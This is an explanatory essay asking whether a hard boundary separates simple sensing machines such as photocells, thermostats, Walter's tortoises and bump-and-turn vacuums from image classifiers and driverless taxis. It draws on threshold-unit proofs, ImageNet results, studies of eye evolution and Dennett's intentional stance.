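# Is There a Hard Boundary Between Simple Sensing or Navigating Machines and Systems That Recognise Objects or Drive Cars?

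## The machines in question and what a hard boundary would be

Machines that sense and respond to their surroundings range from simple to elaborate. A photocell turns on a street lamp at dusk, and a thermostat starts the heating when a room gets cold. Robot vacuums find their way around furniture, image classifiers name the objects in photographs, and driverless taxis carry passengers through cities. If we arrange these machines in a series so that each does somewhat more than the last, a hard boundary would be a non-arbitrary point in the series where something changes in kind.

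People who call a robot vacuum a mere tool and a driverless taxi an agent assume that a hard boundary lies between them. Others see only a difference of degree. Both groups can be right if they have different machines or different kinds of change in mind, so it helps to specify these before arguing.

### Seven machines

The photocell light switch senses only the average light arriving from one patch of its surroundings, and it stores nothing. When the light falls below a set level, the switch closes a circuit and a lamp comes on.

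A thermostat senses the temperature at one spot on a wall. Someone sets a target by hand, and the thermostat switches a boiler on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The boiler warms the air around the thermostat, so the thermostat senses the result of its own action. Engineers call this a closed loop, meaning that a machine's actions change what it senses next. A street lamp's photocell normally faces away from the lamp, which keeps the loop open. If an installer pointed it at the lamp, the lamp would come on, the photocell would detect the light and switch the lamp off, and the cycle would repeat.

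A machine can also close a feedback loop by moving. In December 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter showed the press two small three-wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he had built at his house in Bristol and called tortoises. In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter (1953) counted their working parts as two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch under the shell), two "nerve cells" (radio valves) and two effectors (a driving motor and a steering motor).

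Owen Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* prints in full Walter's operating notes on how these few parts produce the behaviour. In the dark, the steering motor turns the front wheel and the photocell round and round together, so the robot loops across the floor while the photocell sweeps the room. When moderate light enters the photocell, a relay cuts the steering motor and puts the driving motor on full speed, and the robot runs in whatever direction the wheel is pointing. That direction is usually a little off, so the photocell soon loses the light and starts sweeping again, and the robot is better aimed the next time light reaches the photocell. Close to a bright lamp, the photocell's signal becomes strong enough to restart the steering motor at half speed, and the robot swerves away. A bump pushes the shell against the touch switch, which feeds the amplifier's output back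 into its input. The circuit then oscillates about once a second, and the robot alternately shoves and turns until it comes free.

The tortoises stored almost nothing. Walter does mention a short "after-discharge", in which the circuit completes one more oscillation after the obstacle has gone, so for about a second the robot's movement still depends on the earlier bump.

Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroanatomist, simplified the idea further in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments. One of his vehicles has two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels at the back. A wire connects each sensor to the wheel on the same side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. A lamp ahead and to the left excites the left sensor more, so the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. With the wires crossed, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up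 as it gets closer. Braitenberg called the first behaviour fear and the second aggression. Cosma Shalizi's review of the book describes how he went on adding parts until readers can hardly avoid describing the vehicle in mental terms. Shalizi points out that engineers could build every one of the vehicles, and had already built very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

The bump-and-turn robot vacuum is similar to the tortoise, which IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Roomba's Ancestor* presents as its forerunner. *Don't Fear the Robot* (Jones, 2020) describes the core of the first Roomba, which Jones helped design and which went on sale in 2002. One behaviour, Cruise, uses no sensors and constantly signals the motors to drive forward. Another, Escape, responds to two switches on the front bumper. If the left switch closes, Escape signals the motors to spin the robot to the right, and if the right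 one closes, to the left. When both behaviours send signals at once, the code gives priority to Escape. The robot does not track its position, because a position sensor would have added more than $1,000 to its cost at the time.

Jones says the full cleaning task needed more than these two behaviours, and a patent shows what the additions might look like. Jones and Mass (2004), in *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, describe a robot that can spiral outwards, follow the edge of an obstacle, or bounce away from it. The robot stores counts and distances, switching from bouncing to edge-following after a set number of bumps (between about 5 and 15 in one version) and back to bouncing after travelling a certain distance. When HowStuffWorks, which published *Roomba Navigation*, tried out an early Roomba, the robot began with an outward spiral and then headed for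 the perimeter of the room.

A mapping vacuum senses its surroundings with a camera or laser scanner and measures how far its wheels have turned. It builds a map of the rooms while estimating its own position on that map, a procedure known as simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The map and position estimate let it drive in neat rows, return to a patch it has missed, and go straight back to its charger. Some recent models also recognise objects on the floor.

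An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, runs them through a long series of weighted sums, and outputs a label such as "bicycle", usually with a score. It stores the weights, often many millions of them, which a training process set beforehand. It keeps no information from one photograph to the next and doesn't control any moving parts.

A driverless taxi typically senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It stores a detailed street map, its own position, and a running record of the positions and movements of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It steers, brakes and picks a route to the destination the passenger has chosen.

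### Why they do not form one line

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Emily Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) summarises a well-known hierarchy of agents from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI. At the lowest level are simple reflex agents, such as the thermostat and the bump-and-turn vacuum, which follow fixed rules of the form "if this reading, then that action". A vacuum that keeps track of where it has been is at the next level, as a model-based reflex agent. A robot taxi that looks for a route that reaches the destination on time is a goal-based agent, and one that scores the routes for time, cost and comfort and takes the best is a utility-based agent.

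The image classifier has no natural place on this ladder. Its perception is far richer than the vacuum's, but it affects the world less than a thermostat, which senses almost nothing yet controls the heating. The ladder sorts machines by how they choose their actions, which is only one of at least four differences worth separating.

Perception is how many different situations a machine can tell apart using its sensor readings. Internal state is stored information about the past that affects what the machine does now. Breadth of environment is the range of conditions in which the machine does its job. Control over outcomes is how much the machine's output determines what happens next without a person deciding in between.

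| Machine | Perception | Internal state | Breadth of environment | Control over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photocell switch | one light level | none | one fixed spot | one lamp |
| Thermostat | one temperature | none, or a single on/off memory | one building | the heating |
| Tortoise | light in one direction, touch | a trace lasting about a second | a floor with lamps and obstacles | its own path |
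| Bump-and-turn vacuum | touch, nearby walls, drops | counts and distances | most household floors | its own path, the state of the floor |
| Mapping vacuum | the layout of the rooms | a map and a position | most household floors | the same, and the order of work |
| Image classifier | many kinds of object | none between pictures | pictures like those it was trained on | none, until someone uses the label |
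| Driverless taxi | objects, distances, motion | map, position, records of other road users | city streets | the car's path and the safety of people near it |

The machines rank differently in nearly every column. The classifier is near the top for perception and at the bottom for control. The mapping vacuum stores far more than the bump-and-turn vacuum but copes with much the same floors. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook also describes agents along several separate dimensions in *Agent Design Space*. One dimension is how far ahead an agent plans. A dog that comes when called is acting for a reward moments away, while people work now for a holiday months away.

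Control over outcomes also differs from the other three properties because it can change while the machine stays the same. A classifier that labels holiday photographs controls nothing. If an engineer connects the same program, with the same weights, to the brakes of a car, its label "pedestrian" stops the car. An argument that treats a classifier's lack of control as a fact about its perception, or the reverse, confuses two properties that the table lists separately.

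Internal state here means stored information that depends on what happens to the machine while it is running. A Roomba's count of bumps is internal state, since it depends on what that robot has run into in that room. A classifier's weights carry information about the photographs in its training set, and a Roomba's program reflects what its designers learned from their prototypes, but neither is internal state because both stay the same whatever happens to the machine while it is running.

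A reflex machine has no internal state, so its action depends only on its present sensor readings. The photocell switch is one, but several of the other seven machines are not. Many thermostats switch the boiler on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21, to keep it from clicking on and off all day. At 20 degrees, whether the boiler runs depends on which of the two limits the room last crossed. The tortoise's after-discharge is also a form of internal state. A robot vacuum with only Cruise and Escape would be a reflex machine, but the patented robot also counts its bumps. The textbook's simplest category therefore describes a simplified vacuum better than the one the engineers designed, and memory first appears very early in the series, among machines that hardly anyone would call intelligent.

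### Three things "hard boundary" can mean

People who disagree about whether there is a hard boundary are often looking for different kinds of change.

One kind of hard boundary is the presence or absence of a mechanism. A bicycle either has a motor or doesn't, however weak the motor is. Similarly, a robot vacuum either stores a map or doesn't, and an engineer could check by reading its program, whether or not the map helps it clean better.

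Another kind of hard boundary would be a jump in performance, where a small increase in sensors, memory or computing power suddenly let machines do a job they had failed at before. Suppose someone lays a plank out over a stream and keeps swapping it for one a centimetre longer. No one can cross until the plank reaches the far bank, and then anyone can. Whether there is a jump can depend on the measure, though. Someone who recorded how far out over the water a person could walk would see steady progress.

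The third possibility is that a classification has to change because of what the word means. If a hundred people vote, the fifty-first vote for a proposal turns half into a majority. That vote is just like the fiftieth and adds no new mechanism, but anyone who understands the word "majority" must start using it at that point. Legal adulthood also begins sharply, at eighteen in many countries, but legislators could have picked seventeen or twenty-one. A sharp line that is arbitrary in this way is not a hard boundary.

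The two vacuums show that one of these kinds of change can be abrupt while another is gradual. Jones and Mass define a robot's coverage rate as *wv*, the width *w* of its cleaning head times its speed *v*. Its cleaning rate is the area of newly cleaned floor per unit of time. A head 20 centimetres wide that moves at 30 centimetres a second covers 3.6 square metres a minute; if half of the floor under it is already clean, its cleaning rate is only 1.8. The cleaning rate of a robot that moves at random keeps falling because the robot goes over cleaned floor more and more often. A robot with perfect knowledge of where it is and where it has been could keep the two rates equal. A robot with a rough or drifting position estimate would clean at a rate somewhere in between. A robot either stores a position or doesn't, so the change of mechanism is abrupt, but the benefit can grow gradually with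 the accuracy of the estimate. Knowing the program and the cleaning rate isn't enough to decide whether the vacuum also deserves a new name.

### Tools and agents

The most common names for the two sides of such a boundary are "tool" and "agent". A List Apart, a magazine for web designers, illustrates the difference with a hammer and a valet. A good tool lets someone do a task well, while a good agent does the task for them, according to their preferences. A machine that is a tool therefore computes or does something for a user, who decides what happens next. Walter drew a similar contrast in his notes when he wrote that the tortoise was "not a passive machine like a typewriter", because it explored without waiting for anyone to operate it.

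AI textbooks use "agent" more broadly, for anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. By that definition the thermostat is an agent, but it is also a tool to its owner, so the broad senses of the two words overlap and can't separate two kinds of machine. Narrower senses of "agent" add goals, adaptation or autonomy. Adlam and colleagues, for example, require a model of the world and a comparison of possible actions, which rules out the thermostat. The word is now also used to distinguish some AI systems from basic chatbots. According to Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, a basic chatbot takes in text and returns text, while an agent can also act. This distinction depends only on control over outcomes, the one dimension that can change while the program stays the same.

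People want a boundary for practical reasons, mainly to settle who is responsible. As they hand a job over to a machine in stages, they need shared terms for who answers for what at each stage, and VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* treats the search for such terms as the central problem in classifying autonomy. The label matters because people blame agents, such as a valet who dents a car, but not tools. It also affects how closely people watch the machine. A List Apart notes that a tool needs to give its user feedback from moment to moment, while an agent works out of sight and needs attention only now and then. A passenger who treats a car as an agent when its makers built it as a tool is therefore in danger.

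First impressions are a poor guide to which label fits. Walter's tortoise had a small indicator lamp connected to its steering motor. In front of a mirror, the photocell detected the lamp's reflection and the circuit switched the lamp off. The darkness switched it on again, so the robot flickered and jigged. Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition. An old photograph caption describes Elmer and Elsie as a cooperative society that breaks down into ruthless competition once the light in their hutch comes on. Holland suspects the robots were responding at least partly to the candles they carried on their backs so the camera could trace their paths. Half a century later, people who watched the Roomba told Jones what it was thinking. They invariably imagined intentions and intricate plans, though its core program made it drive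 forward until it hit something and then turn.

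## From measuring light to recognising objects

Object recognition is a natural place to look for a hard boundary between a photocell switch and an image classifier. Engineers can build both machines from copies of a single part, so we can add copies one at a time and look for the point where something changes.

### Threshold units

The part is a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the sum exceeds a set value called the threshold. A street lamp's photocell switch is a threshold unit with one input. If its reading runs from 0 in darkness to 1 in full daylight, a weight of −1 and a threshold of −0.2 will switch the lamp on whenever the reading drops below 0.2.

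A unit with two photocells side by side can detect an edge. If the left cell has a weight of 1, the right cell a weight of −1, and the unit a threshold of 0.3, the unit switches on when the left reading exceeds the right one by more than 0.3. This happens where a white wall on the left meets a dark doorway on the right. The unit stays off in front of a plain wall, whether bright or dim.

The same unit misses an edge whose bright side is on the right. Swapping the weights fixes that, but then the unit misses edges of the first kind. To find out whether any weights could catch both, treat each cell as simply lit (1) or dark (0). The unit then has to switch on when exactly one of the two cells is lit. If the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold is *t*, the task sets four conditions:

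- With both cells dark, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* ≥ 0.
- With only the left cell lit, the unit must switch on, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- With only the right cell lit, it must also switch on, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- With both cells lit, it must stay off, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. So neither an engineer nor a program can find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

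Three units in two layers solve the problem. Units A and B each take both photocells as inputs, with weights of 1. A has a threshold of 0.5, so it switches on if at least one cell is lit, and B has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only if both are lit. Unit C takes A with a weight of 1 and B with a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Left cell | Right cell | A | B | Sum at C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
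| dark | dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| lit | dark | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| dark | lit | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| lit | lit | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

Two layers are enough for any rule about which cells are lit. An engineer can give the first layer one unit for every pattern that should count as a "yes", and have the second layer switch on if any of those units does. But thirty-two cells can form about 4.3 billion patterns, so a rule may need an impractically large two-layer machine. Layers beyond the second mostly reduce the number of units needed.

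In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a limit of the same kind for larger images. They considered machines in which many detectors each respond to a small patch of a picture, and one threshold unit adds up their outputs. Such a machine can't detect whether a figure is in one piece.

Three long horizontal bars, one above another, show why. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the upper or the lower bar. If one link goes up and the other goes down, all three bars are connected. If both go up, the lower bar is disconnected, and if both go down, the upper bar is. No detector's patch covers both ends, so the total at the threshold unit is a fixed amount from the middle, plus an amount that depends only on the left link, plus an amount that depends only on the right link. The totals for the two connected figures must each exceed *t*, so their sum exceeds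 2*t*. The totals for the two disconnected figures must each be at most *t*, so their sum is at most 2*t*. But each pair of figures has one upward and one downward link at each end, so the two sums must be equal, which is a contradiction.

The limit on a single threshold unit is an exact, hard boundary in the sense of a mechanism, but it doesn't separate simple machines from sophisticated ones. Many staircases have a lamp with one switch at the top and another at the bottom, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, which no single threshold unit can do. Yann LeCun and colleagues tested a program on the other side of the boundary in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). The program had a single layer of ten weighted sums, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and picked the digit with the highest sum. It read 88% of the handwritten digits in the test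 correctly. Few people who want a line between simple sensing and recognition would count the staircase lamp as recognition and the digit reader as simple sensing.

### Why objects are harder than edges

A digit on a white background is easy to recognise because the ink falls in roughly the same places each time. Most objects vary more. A white mug in the shade can send less light to a camera than a black mug in the sun. If someone in a chequered shirt moves sideways by one square, nearly every pixel on the shirt switches between dark and light, so a program that compares the photographs pixel by pixel measures close to the largest possible difference, even though the shirt is the same. A bicycle's outline from the front is almost completely different from its outline from the side. The classifier has to give all the bicycle pictures one label while distinguishing them from motorcycles and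 wheelchairs, and fixed weights on individual pixels are little help with that.

For years engineers dealt with this by designing features, which are measurements that stay roughly the same when the lighting or position changes. David Lowe's SIFT, from 1999, was among the most widely used. It divides a small patch of the picture into a 4 by 4 grid and measures the strength of the edges in each cell in eight directions, which gives 128 numbers. A shift of one pixel leaves most edges in the same cell, so the numbers barely change. People chose what to measure, and a training process then set the weights on those measurements.

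In a convolutional network, training sets the weights of the measurements too. Each unit in the first layer takes its input from a small patch of the picture, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere in the picture. Later layers take the earlier layers' outputs as inputs. During training, a program gives the network a labelled photograph, works out for each weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with a huge number of photographs. The method needs units whose output changes gradually, because an on/off output doesn't show which way to move a weight. Modern units therefore usually output the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold.

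The best-known record of the change is the ImageNet competition, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants had about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Their programs could make five guesses for each test photograph, and an answer counted as wrong if none of the guesses matched the label.

| Year | Winner's error | Drop in percentage points | Share of the previous error removed |
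|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |

The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network with about 60 million weights. The runner-up, which still used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. In the following years almost all entrants switched to networks.

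The 2012 result is the strongest candidate for a boundary in recognition performance, but it stands out only in percentage points. As a share of the remaining errors, the improvements in 2014 and 2015 were larger, and neither year is usually described as the one when machines began to see. The method was not new in 2012 either, since LeCun and colleagues had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989. The Toronto group had far more photographs, faster processors and some better training techniques. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues estimated in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015) that one well-practised person got 5.1% wrong, and the machines' error rate fell below that figure without any abrupt change in the trend.

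### Is learning the cut-off?

Perhaps the change in kind is that people stopped writing the rules. No one designed the measurements that the 2012 network used, and no one could have chosen its 60 million weights by hand. Someone who calls the photocell switch a mere mechanism can point out that an engineer set its threshold, whereas the network learned its categories from examples.

Learning appears much earlier in the series than this suggests. The hand-designed systems of 2011 also learned the weights in their last stage. Around 1960, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, which had a grid of 400 photocells, learned to sort simple shapes by using small electric motors to turn its adjustable resistors. Some household thermostats now learn when the occupants like the house warm, though they sense little more than the temperature of a hallway.

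Treating learning as a property of the finished machine is also a problem. A training program might arrive at the weights that units A, B and C have above, and the resulting circuit would behave exactly like one that an engineer had set by hand. Similarly, copying 60 million trained weights into a second computer produces an equally good recogniser that was never trained itself. Once its weights are fixed, a classifier follows a rule like the photocell switch's, but with many more terms. Learning matters a great deal to engineers because it finds rules they can't write down, but a machine's training history doesn't by itself put it in a different class from one with the same weights and no such history.

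### How much seeing a task needs

The examples so far have run from one photocell to a camera, with better sensors for harder tasks. *Solving Vision Tasks with Simple Photoreceptors Instead of Cameras* (Atanov, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a moving robot can do with very few light sensors. Each photoreceptor measures only the average colour and brightness of the light from one region of space. Most of the work took place in simulation, using three-dimensional scans of real buildings, where the program rendered the view from each sensor and averaged its pixels.

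They set the simulated robots two navigation tasks. In the first, the robot received the coordinates of a destination and had to get within 20 centimetres of it. A successful trip scored the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken, and a failure scored zero. In the second, the robot had to find a green ball, half a metre in radius, that floated 1.5 metres above the floor at an unknown spot. The robots could move forward 25 centimetres or turn 30 degrees. They all received their own position and heading and had a network with memory of earlier readings, so they did not rely on the photoreceptors alone. The researchers tested the robots in 18 buildings that had not appeared in training.

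For comparison, Atanov and colleagues also trained a blind robot, which got its position and heading but no light readings, and robots with a camera of 128 by 128 pixels. A robot with 32 photoreceptors, one for every 512 camera pixels, clearly outperformed the blind one on both tasks. Robots with 32 to 256 photoreceptors did nearly as well as a camera robot that used the same small network, and sometimes better. They did less well against a camera robot that used ResNet-50, a much deeper network commonly used to process images.

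The small network may have been unable to use most of what the camera supplied. The camera robot also did not perform very well in absolute terms. From the simulator's default camera position, it scored 0.447 on the first task, compared with 0.445 for the blind robot. A better position raised the camera robot's score to 0.518. On the second task, the blind robot found the ball in 11.9% of trials and the camera robot in 36.3%, or 40.5% from the better position. The second task is a fairer test of vision because a robot given its location and destination can do much of the first by feel, which leaves less room for any sensor to improve the score.

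It also let the researchers check whether a photoreceptor robot was detecting the ball or just wandering into it. When they made the ball transparent and repeated the trials, the success rate fell from 31.4% to 13.2%, only a little above the blind robot's. The photoreceptor readings must therefore have guided the robot to the green ball in most of the trials where it succeeded. This does not show that the robot recognised the ball as an object. There was only one kind of target, so a robot that drove towards any large patch of that green could have done just as well without being able to tell a ball from a cushion of the same colour.

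Sensor placement made a large difference, and with some random placements the robots did about as badly as the blind one. Atanov and colleagues therefore let training adjust the placement as well as the driving. At the start of each trial, the program slightly varied the sensors' positions, angles and fields of view, and it gradually shifted towards the placements that earned more reward. This improved 82.5% of the random starting designs, and the height and tilt of the sensors mattered most. The team also asked people to place the sensors by intuition. A few of their designs worked well and others poorly, while the program's design was among the best in most comparisons.

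Results were similar for simulated bodies that had to stand, walk, or spin an object. Two to eight single photoreceptors did about as well as a camera on most of these tasks. More sensors usually helped but sometimes made performance worse, which the researchers attributed to poor placement. They also put a controller with 64 photoreceptors on a real robot, without the position and heading signals. With no real-world training, it drove to the ball in an unfamiliar room. This demonstration did not measure a success rate, but it shows that such sparse sensing can work outside a simulator.

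Navigation and recognition can thus require quite different eyes in a machine. Tiwary, Young and colleagues tested this directly in *What if eye...?* (Science Advances, 2025). They name Walter's tortoise as a forerunner of their work. They started with simulated creatures, each with a single eye that had one photoreceptor and a 45-degree field of view. A program randomly changed the number of eyes, their placement and the number of photoreceptors. Each new creature learned its task from scratch by trial and error, and the program bred the next generation from designs that scored well.

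One population had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the striped walls. At first the successful creatures had many single-photoreceptor eyes spread around the body. From about the fifteenth generation, creatures with fewer eyes but more photoreceptors in each began to take over, and the population settled on seven eyes with four photoreceptors each, 28 in all. The other population had to reach one "food" sphere and avoid similar "poison" spheres, which differed from it only in the rotation of a fine surface pattern. These creatures ended up with two forward-facing eyes of 15 by 15 photoreceptors each, 450 in all.

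The recognising creatures needed about sixteen times as many photoreceptors as the navigating ones, but that figure depends heavily on the choice of spheres. Atanov and colleagues' robots found a bright green ball with far fewer photoreceptors because they could use its colour. If Tiwary and colleagues had made the pattern coarser or painted the food red, a cruder eye would presumably have been enough. The detail needed to tell objects apart increases gradually as the objects become more similar.

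In a further experiment, the researchers kept the recognisers' eyes but made the simulated light behave more realistically. A wide pupil let in plenty of light but blurred the picture, while a narrow one gave a sharp picture that was dark and noisy. Creatures that could change only the size of the pupil evolved something close to a pinhole and then stopped improving. From the thirtieth generation, the researchers also allowed changes to a piece of transparent material in front of the photoreceptors. Performance dipped at first because the early shapes scattered the light. Over the next twenty generations the material became slightly convex, and later it became a proper lens, which kept the picture sharp behind a wide pupil. By generation 130 the best creatures reliably found the food. The lens was a new mechanism that removed a limit on performance, but it evolved through small changes, and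 no single generation separates the creatures with a lens from those without.

When Tiwary and colleagues varied network size and sharpness of vision separately, performance improved steadily with network size only if vision also became sharper. Telling the spheres apart needed sharper eyes than getting through the maze did. Storing more past frames partly made up for a smaller network, particularly when the spheres were moving.

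### Four classes of seeing in animals

Biologists have looked for steps in the same series. Dan-Eric Nilsson, a zoologist at Lund University and a co-author of the simulated-evolution study, sorts behaviour that depends on light into four classes in *The Evolution of Visual Roles* (2022). The first is non-directional light sensing, which an animal can use to tell the time of day or its depth in water. In the second, a shield of dark pigment makes the sensor directional, and the animal turns or scans to find where the light comes from. In the third, the animal simultaneously compares signals from two or more photoreceptors that point in different directions. Nilsson counts this as the start of true vision, and it is enough for keeping a straight course, avoiding obstacles and finding a burrow. The fourth is object vision, which animals use to find prey, avoid predators and recognise mates.

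The machines fit these classes fairly well. The street lamp's photocell belongs in the first. Walter's tortoise, which swept one photocell around the room, belongs in the second, and Braitenberg's vehicle, with its two sensors, is at the bottom of the third. A robot vacuum that navigates by camera but can't identify any objects in the image is higher in the third class. Image classifiers do the visual part of the fourth.

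Nilsson gives good reasons to regard object vision as more than extra resolution. An animal has to separate an object from its background, work out what kind of thing it is, and respond to a predator differently from a mate. Each of these abilities seems useless without the others. He calls the change "not a trivial extension". Object vision also requires large eyes and brains that use a lot of energy, and he notes that only vertebrates, arthropods, and the octopus and its relatives have exploited it fully.

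He also suggests how animals could have evolved object recognition gradually. An animal that returns to a shelter it has used before must recognise a learned pattern, which is close to recognising an object, but the animal is still finding its way around a habitat. Some snails and marine worms are hard to assign to either class. The borders between the lower classes are also unclear. Fruit-fly larvae have eyes that form no image, yet they can pick out fairly complex features of a scene by scanning, according to *Spectral responses across a dorsal–ventral array of dermal sensilla*, a study of light sensing in leeches. *Neuronal connectome of a sensory-motor circuit for visual navigation* describes a marine worm larva that steers with a two-pixel eye, and places it between directional light sensing and low-resolution vision. The paper also suggests that the first image any animal saw may have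 been a bright field above a dark one.

Classes of behaviour can therefore be distinct even when the eyes that support them change smoothly. In *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, Nilsson (2009) calls this task-punctuated evolution. Animals acquire visual tasks one at a time, while the size and shape of the eye vary almost continuously between individuals.

Nilsson and Susanne Pelger quantified the continuous part in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994). They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, let it deepen into a pit, narrowed the opening, and gradually formed a lens. Every change had to sharpen the image. Reaching an eye like a fish's took 1,829 steps of 1%, such as making a part 1% longer. Compounded, those steps amount to about an 80-million-fold change (1.01 to the power of 1,829). With deliberately cautious assumptions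 about how fast selection works, they would take fewer than 400,000 generations.

The figure of 1,829 is arbitrary, since steps of 10% would reduce it to about 190. More importantly, the eye improves at every step, so a lineage would never need a large, sudden change. However, the model leaves out the brain, which does most of the work of separating objects from their background. The model is therefore good evidence that optics has no hard boundary, but it provides little evidence about recognition.

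### Recognition in vacuums and in the best current models

A robot vacuum benefits from recognising objects because, as Nilsson says of animals, different objects call for different responses. A bump-and-turn vacuum responds in the same way to anything that triggers its bumper switch. That works for chair legs, but not for a phone cord, which can wrap around the brushes, or for a dog's mess, which the robot then spreads through the house. iRobot's Roomba j7, released in 2021, had a front camera and a program trained to recognise cords and pet waste so that the robot could steer around them. iRobot promised to replace any j7 that failed to avoid solid pet waste in its first year.

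As with a map, a vacuum either has such a program or doesn't, but some programs work better than others. The program scores what the camera sees for "pet waste", and the robot keeps away if the score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is low, the robot also avoids dark socks and toys and leaves dirt around them, but if it is high, the robot will eventually drive through pet waste. The last step of the calculation is the same comparison with a threshold that switches on a street lamp, and someone at the company has to choose the threshold.

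The best current systems can do much more than name objects. They are general-purpose language models that also take in images, and people can ask them almost anything about a picture. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a test of what they can infer from a scene, such as whether a plough's chains are under load or which way the wind is blowing a flag. Elorian, an AI company, built the test with Scale AI, using 522 questions about photographs and short videos. People answered 93.1% correctly, while the best model in the October results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, managed 53.6%. These models can easily name the flag but find it harder to work out what its shape implies about the wind. The test does not settle whether either ability amounts to representing the world.

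AI models perform unevenly even on simple visual tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and four closely related versions of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

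Models fail less often in everyday use than on these questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the questions from seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Given four tries at each version, the top five models found the right answer at least once in every family of questions, so they had the ability but applied it unreliably. A model that counts the steaming mugs correctly on three tries and miscounts them on the fourth can't be clearly classed as able or unable to recognise things. Drawing a boundary by performance requires picking a success rate, and these results give no reason to prefer one rate over another.

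## Whether representing the world begins at a definite point

A representation is an internal state that stands for something in the world and can be wrong about it. A footprint has the shape of the shoe that made it but can't be wrong about the shoe, so it isn't a representation in this sense. An image classifier that outputs "bicycle" for a picture of a wheelchair seems to have made an error. A photocell switch that turns on a street lamp during an eclipse is harder to judge, because we could say either that it mistook the eclipse for night or that it responded correctly to low light. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in the machine makes one of these descriptions correct, and about whether representation starts at a definite point in a series of machines.

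### Treating a thermostat as a believer

In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett argued that representing the world has no definite starting point. He begins with three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing works as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player takes this stance when she expects the computer to leave a knight alone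 because it would lose a rook by taking it.

Dennett's main premise is that any system is a believer in the full sense if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour using the intentional stance. On his view, there is no further fact about whether it "really" believes anything.

This seems to count too many things as having beliefs. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett replies that the prediction gains us nothing, since we already knew the lectern would stay put and picked the beliefs to fit.

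Robert Nozick raised a different worry, that the intentional stance might be needed only by people who don't know enough physics. He imagined Martians who could predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of particles. Dennett answers that they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords, and the market will react the same way to all of them. Only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires can see what these movements have in common. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works on a given system is an objective matter.

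Dennett's approach of treating a system as if it had beliefs just about works on a thermostat. We could credit it with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Dennett immediately withdraws part of this, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of boilers. All we can say is that it registers that some A is too F. If an engineer attached the same control mechanism to other sensors and outputs, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The thermostat's state is about this boiler only because the thermostat happens to be connected to it.

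Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it more to do, including choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping on the doors. Each addition leaves fewer jobs, other than heating a building, that the device's internal states could serve. An eye that detects shivering people, for example, doesn't help to control a water tank. Eventually only one interpretation of those states is left in practice, though never in principle, and we then say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room.

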